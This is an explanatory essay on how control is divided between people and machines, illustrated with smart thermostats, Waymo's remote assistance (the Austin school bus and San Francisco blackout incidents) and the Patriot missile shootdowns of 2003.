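# Human control, machine monitoring and hybrids: three patterns for systems shared by people and machines

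## The three patterns and how to tell them apart

Human-in-the-loop control is the part of control engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour depends partly on a person. Examples include a pilot flying an airliner through a computer, a person with diabetes wearing an automatic insulin pump, and anyone turning up a thermostat. These systems differ in how they divide the work between person and machine, and in what happens when the two conflict.

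*Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, 2013) sorts systems shared by people and machines into three patterns. In some, a person directly controls the machine. In others, the machine monitors people and acts where appropriate. The rest are hybrids of the two. Most of the paper is about obstacles. Engineers had no full picture of the kinds of human-in-the-loop control, and the three patterns were a first step towards one. Engineers also needed better ways to derive models of human behaviour, and did not know how to fit such models into the formal methods of control theory.

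Five years later, Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney (2018) divided autonomous systems in the same way in *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making*, without citing the earlier paper. They wanted to combine human judgement with machine measurement. They argue that people have limited time and information and rarely know all their options, while a machine can store more alternatives and evaluate them more accurately. Their examples of shared systems are fly-by-wire aircraft, driver assistance and medical devices, and they point out that success in all of these depends on what the person does as well as on the machine. But they state the classification in one sentence and do not say which example belongs to which pattern, so a reader who wants to use it has to work out the boundaries.

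In *human control*, a person directs the machine by steering it, giving it commands or approving its actions. In *machine monitoring*, the machine monitors the person, or the effects of the person's actions, and acts when the conditions set in its program are met. In a *hybrid*, the person gives some of the commands, and the machine also monitors and acts on its own.

### Feedback and the person's place in it

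Most of these systems run on feedback: something measures a result and uses the measurement to correct it. ASHRAE's *Fundamentals of Control*, the control chapter in the handbook of the American heating and cooling engineers' society, lists the parts that every feedback loop needs. There must be a sensor, a controller, and a device that can change what the sensor reads. In a heated room the sensor is a thermometer and the device might be a steam valve. The controller compares the reading with the *set point*, the target value that it tries to hold, and engineers call the difference the error. An ordinary home thermostat only switches the furnace on or off. A proportional controller works by degrees. Its output is

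V = K·e + V₀

where e is the error, K fixes how strongly the controller responds, and V₀ is the output at zero error. The room warms, the error shrinks, the valve closes a little, and the cycle starts again.

A person can run this cycle without a machine. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a technician who controls the temperature of an industrial oven. The technician reads the thermometer, holds a target in mind, and turns dials or opens vents to close the gap. An automatic controller runs the same loop with a sensor, a stored set point and a heater. Schrills and Franke divide the loop into an input (the current state), a reference (the desired state) and an output (the action that narrows the difference). They offer these terms as a vocabulary for designers, not as a tested theory. The terms are useful because a person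 can take over one part of the loop and leave the others to the machine.

In *supervisory control*, a form of human control, the machine does the moment-to-moment work and the person sets goals, gives commands or steps in. Munir and colleagues describe two kinds. In the first, the process runs by itself most of the time and the person adjusts it when necessary, typically by changing a set point. In the second, the machine carries out a command from the person, reports the result and waits for the next command. Their example of the second kind is a robotic arm on a wheelchair, which reaches for and grips the object the user picks.

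The two kinds make different demands on attention. The user of the arm has something to do at every step, while the supervisor of a process that runs itself may have nothing to do for hours. People's attention declines as they watch a system that rarely requires action, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Schrills and Franke list related problems from decades of automation research: operators lose track of the situation, misjudge how far to trust the system, and lose the skills they would need to take over.

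Munir and colleagues also divide machine monitoring into two kinds. An *open-loop* monitor only reports its measurements. A sleep tracker, for example, shows users how well they slept but does nothing to change how they sleep the next night. A *closed-loop* monitor acts on its measurements. Home care, another of their settings, can use either kind. A monitor that sends a patient's readings to a nurse is open-loop, and it helps only if the nurse reads them. One that uses the same sensors to switch off a forgotten stove is closed-loop.

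Control engineers also use these words in another sense. In ASHRAE's handbook, an open-loop controller acts but never measures the result. The handbook's example is an outdoor thermostat that sends a building more heat as the weather gets colder, whatever the temperature indoors. In the monitoring sense, which is the one that matters for the three patterns, open loop means that the machine reports and someone else acts.

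### One house, three heating systems

The simplest version is a dial on the wall. The resident picks a temperature and the thermostat holds it. This is human control of the set-point kind, and it relies on the resident remembering to adjust the dial. If everyone goes out and nobody does, the furnace heats an empty house. *The Smart Thermostat* (Lu, Sookoor and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that turning the equipment off during sleep and absence would save 20 to 30% of the energy, but hardly anyone will adjust a dial several times a day. Programmable thermostats can make these changes on a schedule, but in studies the paper cites, households that had them used more energy on average than households with manual controls, because people programmed them wrongly or disabled them.

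Lu and colleagues, including Stankovic, built a closed-loop machine monitoring system that controls a home's temperature without commands from the resident. It uses motion sensors and door switches that cost about $5 apiece. Every five minutes, a statistical model estimates whether the residents are active, asleep or away, using the time of day, the number of recent sensor signals and the rooms they came from. When the model gives a high probability that everyone has left, the system lets the temperature fall. Even the target temperatures come from a published standard rather than from the resident.

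To test the system, the team put sensors in eight homes for one or two weeks each and fed the records into a simulation of one carefully measured house. The system cut energy use by 28% on average. A simpler rule, which switched to the lower temperature after five minutes without a sensor signal, saved 6.8%, but it increased consumption in four of the eight homes because it repeatedly had to reheat the house quickly with inefficient equipment. The 28% saving is simulated, and the comparison is with a house that holds its set point day and night, so a resident who already turns the thermostat down would gain less.

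A hybrid thermostat lets the resident choose the temperature and also detects when the room is empty. *Why occupancy-responsive adaptive thermostats do not always save* (Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of one in student residences at the University of California, Davis. Students chose their own room temperature, within any limits set by the building's managers. When the sensors found a room empty, the thermostat let the temperature drift, but only as far as the room could recover within a fixed time after the student returned. In two buildings, the researchers switched this absence feature on and off in alternate weeks. Over the summer, when the rooms housed conference guests and average occupancy was about 10%, the feature cut cooling energy by 25 to 29%. During term, savings ranged from zero to 6.4% across all the buildings and methods of comparison.

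The term-time result surprised the researchers, because cooling equipment in the empty rooms hardly ran. They traced it to students going out for a few hours while their neighbours stayed in. This left empty rooms scattered among occupied ones, and many absences ended before a room had drifted to its relaxed temperature. In the team's idealised model, cooling a room back down took about as much energy as the drift had saved. The thermostat worked properly, but the building saved very little, because the value of accurate monitoring depends on the action that follows.

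### Four questions that place a system

"Human control" is the loosest of the three categories, and this is the main weakness of the classification. It covers both a crane operator with a joystick and a householder who changes the thermostat in October and again in April. In Schrills and Franke's terms, the crane operator supplies the output continuously, while the householder supplies the reference twice a year. Older work separated such cases. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Thomas Sheridan's distinction between direct teleoperation and supervisory control. Using one label for both hides how quickly the person must react and how much they know about the situation when they must act.

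Four questions recover most of what the label loses.

One way to tell the patterns apart is by who acts by default. Wilson and colleagues ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first. Two systems with the same screen, button and operator can differ on this point, so that if the operator leaves the room, one carries on and the other stops.

The three patterns differ in who watches whom. The person may watch the machine, the machine may watch the person, or each may watch the other. Sometimes neither does much watching, even when the organisation chart assigns them that role.

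One way to tell the patterns apart is by who has *final authority*, meaning who prevails when person and machine disagree. This can differ from who is in control by default. An autopilot may fly for hours but yield at once when the pilot takes the controls. Authority can also shift between person and machine within one system, depending on the circumstances.

What does the system do when the person or machine monitoring it is absent, overloaded or wrong? This *fallback* is often hard to find because designers tend to describe the normal case at length.

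Applied to the heating systems, the questions give these answers.

| | Dial on the wall | Thermostat that detects absence | Hybrid in student rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default | Thermostat, at the last set point | Thermostat, at standard temperatures | Thermostat, at the student's set point |
| Who watches whom | Resident notices the room's warmth | Machine watches the residents | Student notices the warmth; machine watches for absence |
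| Final authority | Resident | Machine | Student when present, within the managers' limits; machine when the room is empty |
| Fallback | The last set point stays, even in an empty house | In winter, a floor of 10 °C protects the building | The room drifts only as far as it can recover in a fixed time |

The third column includes building managers, whom the three patterns leave out. They neither adjust the rooms hour by hour nor watch the students, but they can set the range within which everyone else operates. In the second column, the odd case is the system described by Lu and colleagues. If its model counts a resident who is sitting still with a book as absent, the resident can overrule the system only by getting up and moving about.

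### Watching the person and watching the results

Machine monitoring covers two kinds of machine. The absence detector tracks where people are, whether they move and whether they sleep. Other monitors check only what a person's commands will do. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the general design, which aerospace engineers call run-time assurance. A primary controller issues a command, such as an amount of thrust. A second system, simple enough for engineers to understand completely, checks the command against safety limits and changes it if it would break them. The second system works the same way whether the primary controller is a human pilot or a neural network, because it receives only the controller's output.

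This is an advantage because a monitor of results needs a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which engineers are good at building. A monitor of persons needs a model of human behaviour, the second obstacle on Munir and colleagues' 2013 list. Researchers were still working on such models when Vempaty and colleagues called for ones that account for stress, anxiety and fatigue. Watching people also intrudes on them. Lu and colleagues avoided cameras and wearable tags partly for that reason, and accepted coarser data.

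However, problems show up late in results. A driver who is falling asleep on a straight, empty road may stay in the lane for some time. A system that checks only the car's path can't react until the car starts to drift, while one that watches the driver's eyes might act earlier but sometimes mistake a squint for drowsiness. Driver assistance often includes both kinds of monitor. It is therefore useful to know exactly what any monitoring system's sensors observe.

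### In, on and out of the loop

More familiar terms are human in, on and out of the loop, which Hobbs and Li define by what the machine may do alone. With a human *in* the loop, the machine takes no action without a person's approval. With a human *on* the loop, it acts independently while a person receives status reports and gives guidance. With a human *out* of the loop, it acts by itself, perhaps after some initial instructions.

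Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems are both forms of human control. In the strict form, human in the loop, a person approves every action before it happens. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of human-in-the-loop systems in industry, describes a typical factory version in which the system interprets the data and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate it and carry it out. A human on the loop supervises the system. This scale measures how closely a person oversees a machine, but it doesn't cover machines that oversee people. For example, a pilot whose commands pass through a safety monitor is in the loop in the ordinary sense, yet the monitor can overrule the pilot. The three patterns are meant to record this second relationship.

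Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor. They note that "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to, which gives little indication of whether anyone will. They also distinguish being kept "in the loop" by colleagues from being part of a control loop. The first means receiving information and normally doing nothing with it, while a control loop changes what happens next. They add that a person's presence does not guarantee improvement, citing a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. This is evidence against assuming that a hybrid must outperform its parts, but it does not show that hybrids fail in general. Studies of decision tasks provide little evidence about,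 for example, a machine that brakes for a driver who has not seen an obstacle.

Control engineers have another scheme. Samad's *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (2023) sorts systems into four templates: human-in-the-controller; human-in-the-plant, where "plant" means whatever the controller regulates; a symbiosis in which person and machine share control; and humans-in-multiagent-loops, which an earlier version, Samad's *Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2020), called "humans-in-control-loops". *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) gives a very similar list with examples. People can be the objects of control, as in home comfort systems; operators or decision makers, as with autopilots and remote control; or agents among other agents, as in systems that manage traffic and pedestrians together. The list also includes symbiosis, a close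 working partnership.

The match with the three patterns is loose. Human-in-the-controller corresponds fairly well to human control, and symbiosis overlaps with the hybrid. Human-in-the-plant comes nearest to machine monitoring, but the two differ, as home heating shows. A resident who sets the dial on the wall directs the heating, so it is human control. The 2018 list files it under people as objects of control because the system regulates the resident's comfort. Both classifications are right, since the three patterns are based on who gives the orders and the 2018 list on where the person sits in the control diagram. The multi-agent template has no counterpart among the three patterns, which assume one person and one machine at a time.

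### Missed hazards, false interventions and time budgets

Judging whether a system is safe requires counting two kinds of error, because knowing its pattern is not enough. A *missed hazard* is a danger that the person or machine on watch fails to stop. A *false intervention* is an action taken to stop a danger that was not there.

The thermostat is a harmless example of both errors. If the hazard is heating an empty house, a miss is leaving the heat on when nobody is home, and a false intervention is letting the temperature fall while someone is there. Under the crude rule, the designer chooses how long the sensors must detect nothing before the system reacts. Lu and colleagues tried waits from 5 to 120 minutes. Longer waits produced fewer false interventions and more misses. The five-minute wait did best overall and was right 78% of the time. Their statistical model was right 88% of the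 time and made fewer errors of both kinds. Moving a threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better information or better use of it.

Because real dangers are rare, even an accurate monitor can make more false interventions than correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger arises in one hour out of 10,000, and that a monitor catches 99% of dangers and intervenes needlessly in only 0.1% of safe hours. In 100,000 hours, it would stop nearly all of the 10 dangers but also make about 100 false interventions, or about ten for every correct one. Hobbs and Li report that frequent false alarms and nuisance activations can lead people to switch such systems off. The threshold therefore isn't the only link between the two error rates, because false interventions can also lead to missed dangers when people turn the monitor off.

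The remaining measure is the *time budget*: the time between the first sign of a danger and the last moment at which anyone can still avert it. Whoever is on watch has to fit several steps into it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time budget

Designers easily forget the last term on the left. Part of it is what ASHRAE calls dead time, the delay between a change in the controller's output and the first measurable effect. The time budget also limits which patterns can work. Hobbs and Li recommend human approval for decisions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a supervisory role where human decisions may come too slowly. If the budget is shorter than the time a person needs to grasp the situation, the person can't make an informed veto in time.

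Even a heating system can have too little time to respond if it waits for people to come home. In the house that Lu and colleagues measured, the most efficient stage of the heating system took about 15 minutes to raise the temperature by one degree Fahrenheit. Recovery from a typical eight-degree setback therefore takes 8 × 15 = 120 minutes. The system has to start heating before residents arrive, using a forecast based on past arrival times, and keep a faster but less efficient heater in reserve for those who come home sooner. In the simulations, residents still spent an average of 48 minutes a day in a house that had not reached its set point.

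## Robotaxis that ask a remote worker what to do

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars steer, brake and choose their own speed. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a traffic light that has gone dark, it can send a question to a worker in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away, who sends back an answer. Waymo calls this remote assistance and calls the workers agents.

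This is the most limited form of human control. A crane operator moves the load and a householder picks the temperature, but a Waymo agent takes part only when the car requests help, usually for a few seconds. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a February post on the company's blog, about 70 agents worldwide are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so the arrangement works only if the cars rarely need help, or at least rarely all need it at once.

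### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that run self-driving cars and trucks how their remote workers operate. Waymo's letter to Markey (2026) gives the steps of a request:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a request. Sometimes it does so even when it could go ahead without help.
2. The system assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question.
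3. The agent reviews the request and enters an answer.
4. The software compares the answer with what its sensors now show, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for agents in Arizona and Michigan and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, so a question and its answer together spend about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. Including the time the agent needs to read and respond, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps driving while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent replies.

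An extra fifth of a second hardly matters to a remote worker checking whether a traffic light is working, but it would matter a great deal to one steering the car. Waymo does not allow remote steering. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote workers more power. It said in its reply to Markey that they can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

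Agents' tasks range from checking that a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the side of the street, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The child reported minor injuries.

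Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they avoid the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring that is a serious problem for drivers who must supervise from inside the car. But they also cannot catch a mistake if the software's confidence is too high to trigger a request. When a request does arrive, the agent has not been following the trip and has to understand the scene within seconds.

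### Advice or control

Waymo insists that its agents advise the car and do not control it. It rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout, and says the car can refuse a suggestion. In one example, an agent proposes a path and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

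Senator Edward J. Markey was not persuaded, and his office published the companies' answers with its own criticisms in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, which Markey believes hides how autonomous the cars are. Only Waymo had agents overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies, and no federal standard sets an acceptable limit.

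The criticism of delays is the weaker part of this case. Markey's staff cite a study suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous, but it concerns remote driving, and the staff acknowledge that no research has found a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The missing request rates are a more serious problem. Waymo calls them a trade secret and argues that people would learn little from the raw number because the car resolves most requests itself. But without that number, nobody outside the company can work out whether 70 agents are enough.

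The word "advice" fits some requests better than others. A suggested path is advice, because the car can check it against its own sensors. But when a car has stopped and is waiting for a yes or no, the answer works as permission to proceed.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, hinged signs that signal other drivers to stop. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

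NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, uses video to reconstruct how a Waymo car with nobody in it passed a school bus. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

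The car had correctly stopped, but the remote agent missed the hazard and gave an answer that let the car pass the bus. The agent had time to decide, since a stationary car can wait. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers at the scene did no better, but the agent's job was to answer this question.

Markey's staff ask whether the agent lacked an American licence or whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's delays are shortest, and the bus was standing still. They also ask why the car followed unsafe guidance, even though every company had assured them that its vehicles would ignore it.

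A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it asks a remote agent about a bus's signals, it does so because its software has not settled the matter, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Although the car formally had final authority, the agent had it in practice, at least for questions of fact.

The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could deny either. Passing a bus that is loading can kill a child, while waiting for one that is not loading wastes a minute or so, so a more cautious system might consult a second agent before the car drives past a possible school bus. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and people using other systems are known to approve requests out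 of habit, but nothing published so far shows that haste or habit played a part here.

The incident was one of many. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. It said it had finished installing the update in mid-November, about two months before the car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus.

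### Late answers in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company wrote just after the blackout.

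Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

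Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a stoppage, a halt of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, but some news reports and city officials wrongly described the figure as more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Waymo notes that the count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

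Even so, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's lawyer had told the state commission in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

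Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that it did not because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations first. That is a reasonable way to avoid stranding riders in a blackout, but cars that keep driving through dark intersections also keep sending requests to remote workers.

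The Austin car moved when it should have waited, but many of the cars that waited in San Francisco could have gone, so their stops were false interventions. Each stop was cautious on its own, but hundreds of them together blocked the streets. They also exposed a gap in the fallback. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can drive on and find a safe place to pull over, but during the blackout the problem was slow answers, and some cars stayed where they were.

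Waymo describes its system as level 4 on the standard industry scale, which means the car can reach a safe state without human help. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that level 3 is arguably the better label if a car pauses in a traffic lane in a way no human driver would.

### How a queue forms

No company would reveal how often its cars ask for help, so the request rates and answer time in the calculation below are invented. The fleet of 3,000 and the 70 agents are Waymo's figures for February 2026, and 829 is its count of cars in the blackout area.

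If an answer takes 30 seconds, one agent can give two a minute, and 70 agents can give 140.

| How often cars ask (illustrative) | Requests per minute | Result with 140 answers per minute |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 cars ask once every two hours | 3,000 ÷ 120 = 25 | Agents are busy 18% of the time |
| All 3,000 cars ask once every 20 minutes | 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 | The queue at first grows by 10 a minute |
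| 829 cars in a blackout ask every 4 minutes; the other 2,171 ask every two hours | 207 + 18 = 225 | The queue at first grows by 85 a minute |

The queue does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. In the blackout example it levels off when the average wait W, in minutes and including the answer itself, satisfies

829/(4 + W) + 2,171/(120 + W) = 140

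This gives a W of about 2.8 minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage under California's definition. If cars stand still while they wait, about 340 of the 829 would be stopped at any moment. If every city shares the same pool of agents, a car in Phoenix with an unrelated question would wait just as long.

Other invented rates would give a different wait, but agents who are idle four-fifths of the time on an ordinary day can still fall far behind when the cars in one city all meet the same difficulty. A shared pool of agents relies on cars needing help at different times. A taxi company with a driver in every car doesn't face this risk.

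A larger fleet could also overload the pool of agents. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. Even if each car sent only one request every two hours, the fleet would send about 167 requests a minute, too many for 70 agents to answer. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves, and says staffing will change accordingly.

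The calculation leaves out factors that could shorten or lengthen a real queue. Cars withdraw many requests after solving the problem themselves, and a company can call in more staff. But Smith points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so a car might get an answer and still be unable to move. Someone would then have to work out which car to release first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as a separate case. Smith suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

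### Changes at Waymo and proposed rules

After the blackout, Waymo set up internal alerts that go off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer questions. At the March hearing, company representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they could not give a number. They also would not commit to linking the cars' software to the city's warnings so that the cars could avoid an emergency scene.

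Marking the blackout region is sensible because fewer questions mean a shorter queue, but it removes a human check. The cars now cross more dark intersections without asking an agent. Whether that is safer depends on how often the agents' confirmations prevented mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer robotaxis into service if necessary, which keeps the human check but means offering fewer rides.

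The school bus problem remains unresolved. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations.

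The NTSB is still investigating the January incident and similar ones in Austin, and it has added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The board intends to issue safety recommendations.

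Lawmakers have mostly focused on emergencies. A 2024 California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress that would create standard procedures for self-driving vehicles that encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). The same month, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

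Remote assistance has received less attention. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate it and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The most specific proposal is a revised bill in Washington, DC. It would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set a ratio of operators to vehicles, according to Rogers' *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026). A ratio would help only if the city based it on demand during an emergency, since one based on an ordinary day could leave cars waiting for an operator in the next blackout.

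## Missile batteries with a human veto

A robotaxi that is unsure about a traffic light can stop until a remote worker answers, but an air defence crew has only until the missile arrives, so engineers have given the machine more of the work. The Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, can track a target, classify it and fire without an order for that shot. Under this form of supervisory control, the crew's only role is to veto a shot.

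During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people on board. The inquiries into these false interventions show how little the crews knew when they had to decide.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. It compares an object's flight profile with stored criteria and also uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The computer treats a missing reply as one sign of an enemy, although the aircraft's equipment may just be broken. The crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review's description of the control station.

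*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes for the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 incidents.

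The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s Army system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. Early studies found its software too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to manage step by step. In Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode more than it should have.

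The mode also left crews with long watches and little to do. An Army general later described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews were subject to the vigilance decrement, and they had very little time to act when something did happen.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how a Patriot battery came to fire on it. The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them, and the IFF query got no reply. The crew had about a minute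 to decide, and they launched under rules of engagement that allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

The computer had matched the Tornado's descent to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought these much too broad and wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the battery crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But crews have a strong reason to fire quickly when they believe a missile is heading for their own radar.

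Several checks that might have exposed the mistake had failed before the symbol appeared. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that coalition aircraft also used. The board believed this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board used the term "autonomous" for operating without a direct link to headquarters, not for the computer firing by itself.

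The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had mainly practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and not been negligent. The British board listed those rules among the causes and did not dispute that the crew had followed them.

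### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This created a third arrangement, which carried a hidden risk.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Authorises the shot |
| Automatic | The system fires at what it classifies as a threat | Halts the shot or aborts the missile |
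| Automatic, launchers on standby | Nothing fires | Sets launchers to ready, which lets the system fire at once |

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named American Patriots as a top concern. According to Hawley, radar interference near Karbala produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

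The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version, from a Central Command summary, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each one's report made the other two "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered a launch. The summary did not explain how anyone could confuse an aeroplane with something so much faster. In Hawley's account, the track on the screen was never the aeroplane, which explains the confusion. But the two accounts leave open whether the director meant to fire.

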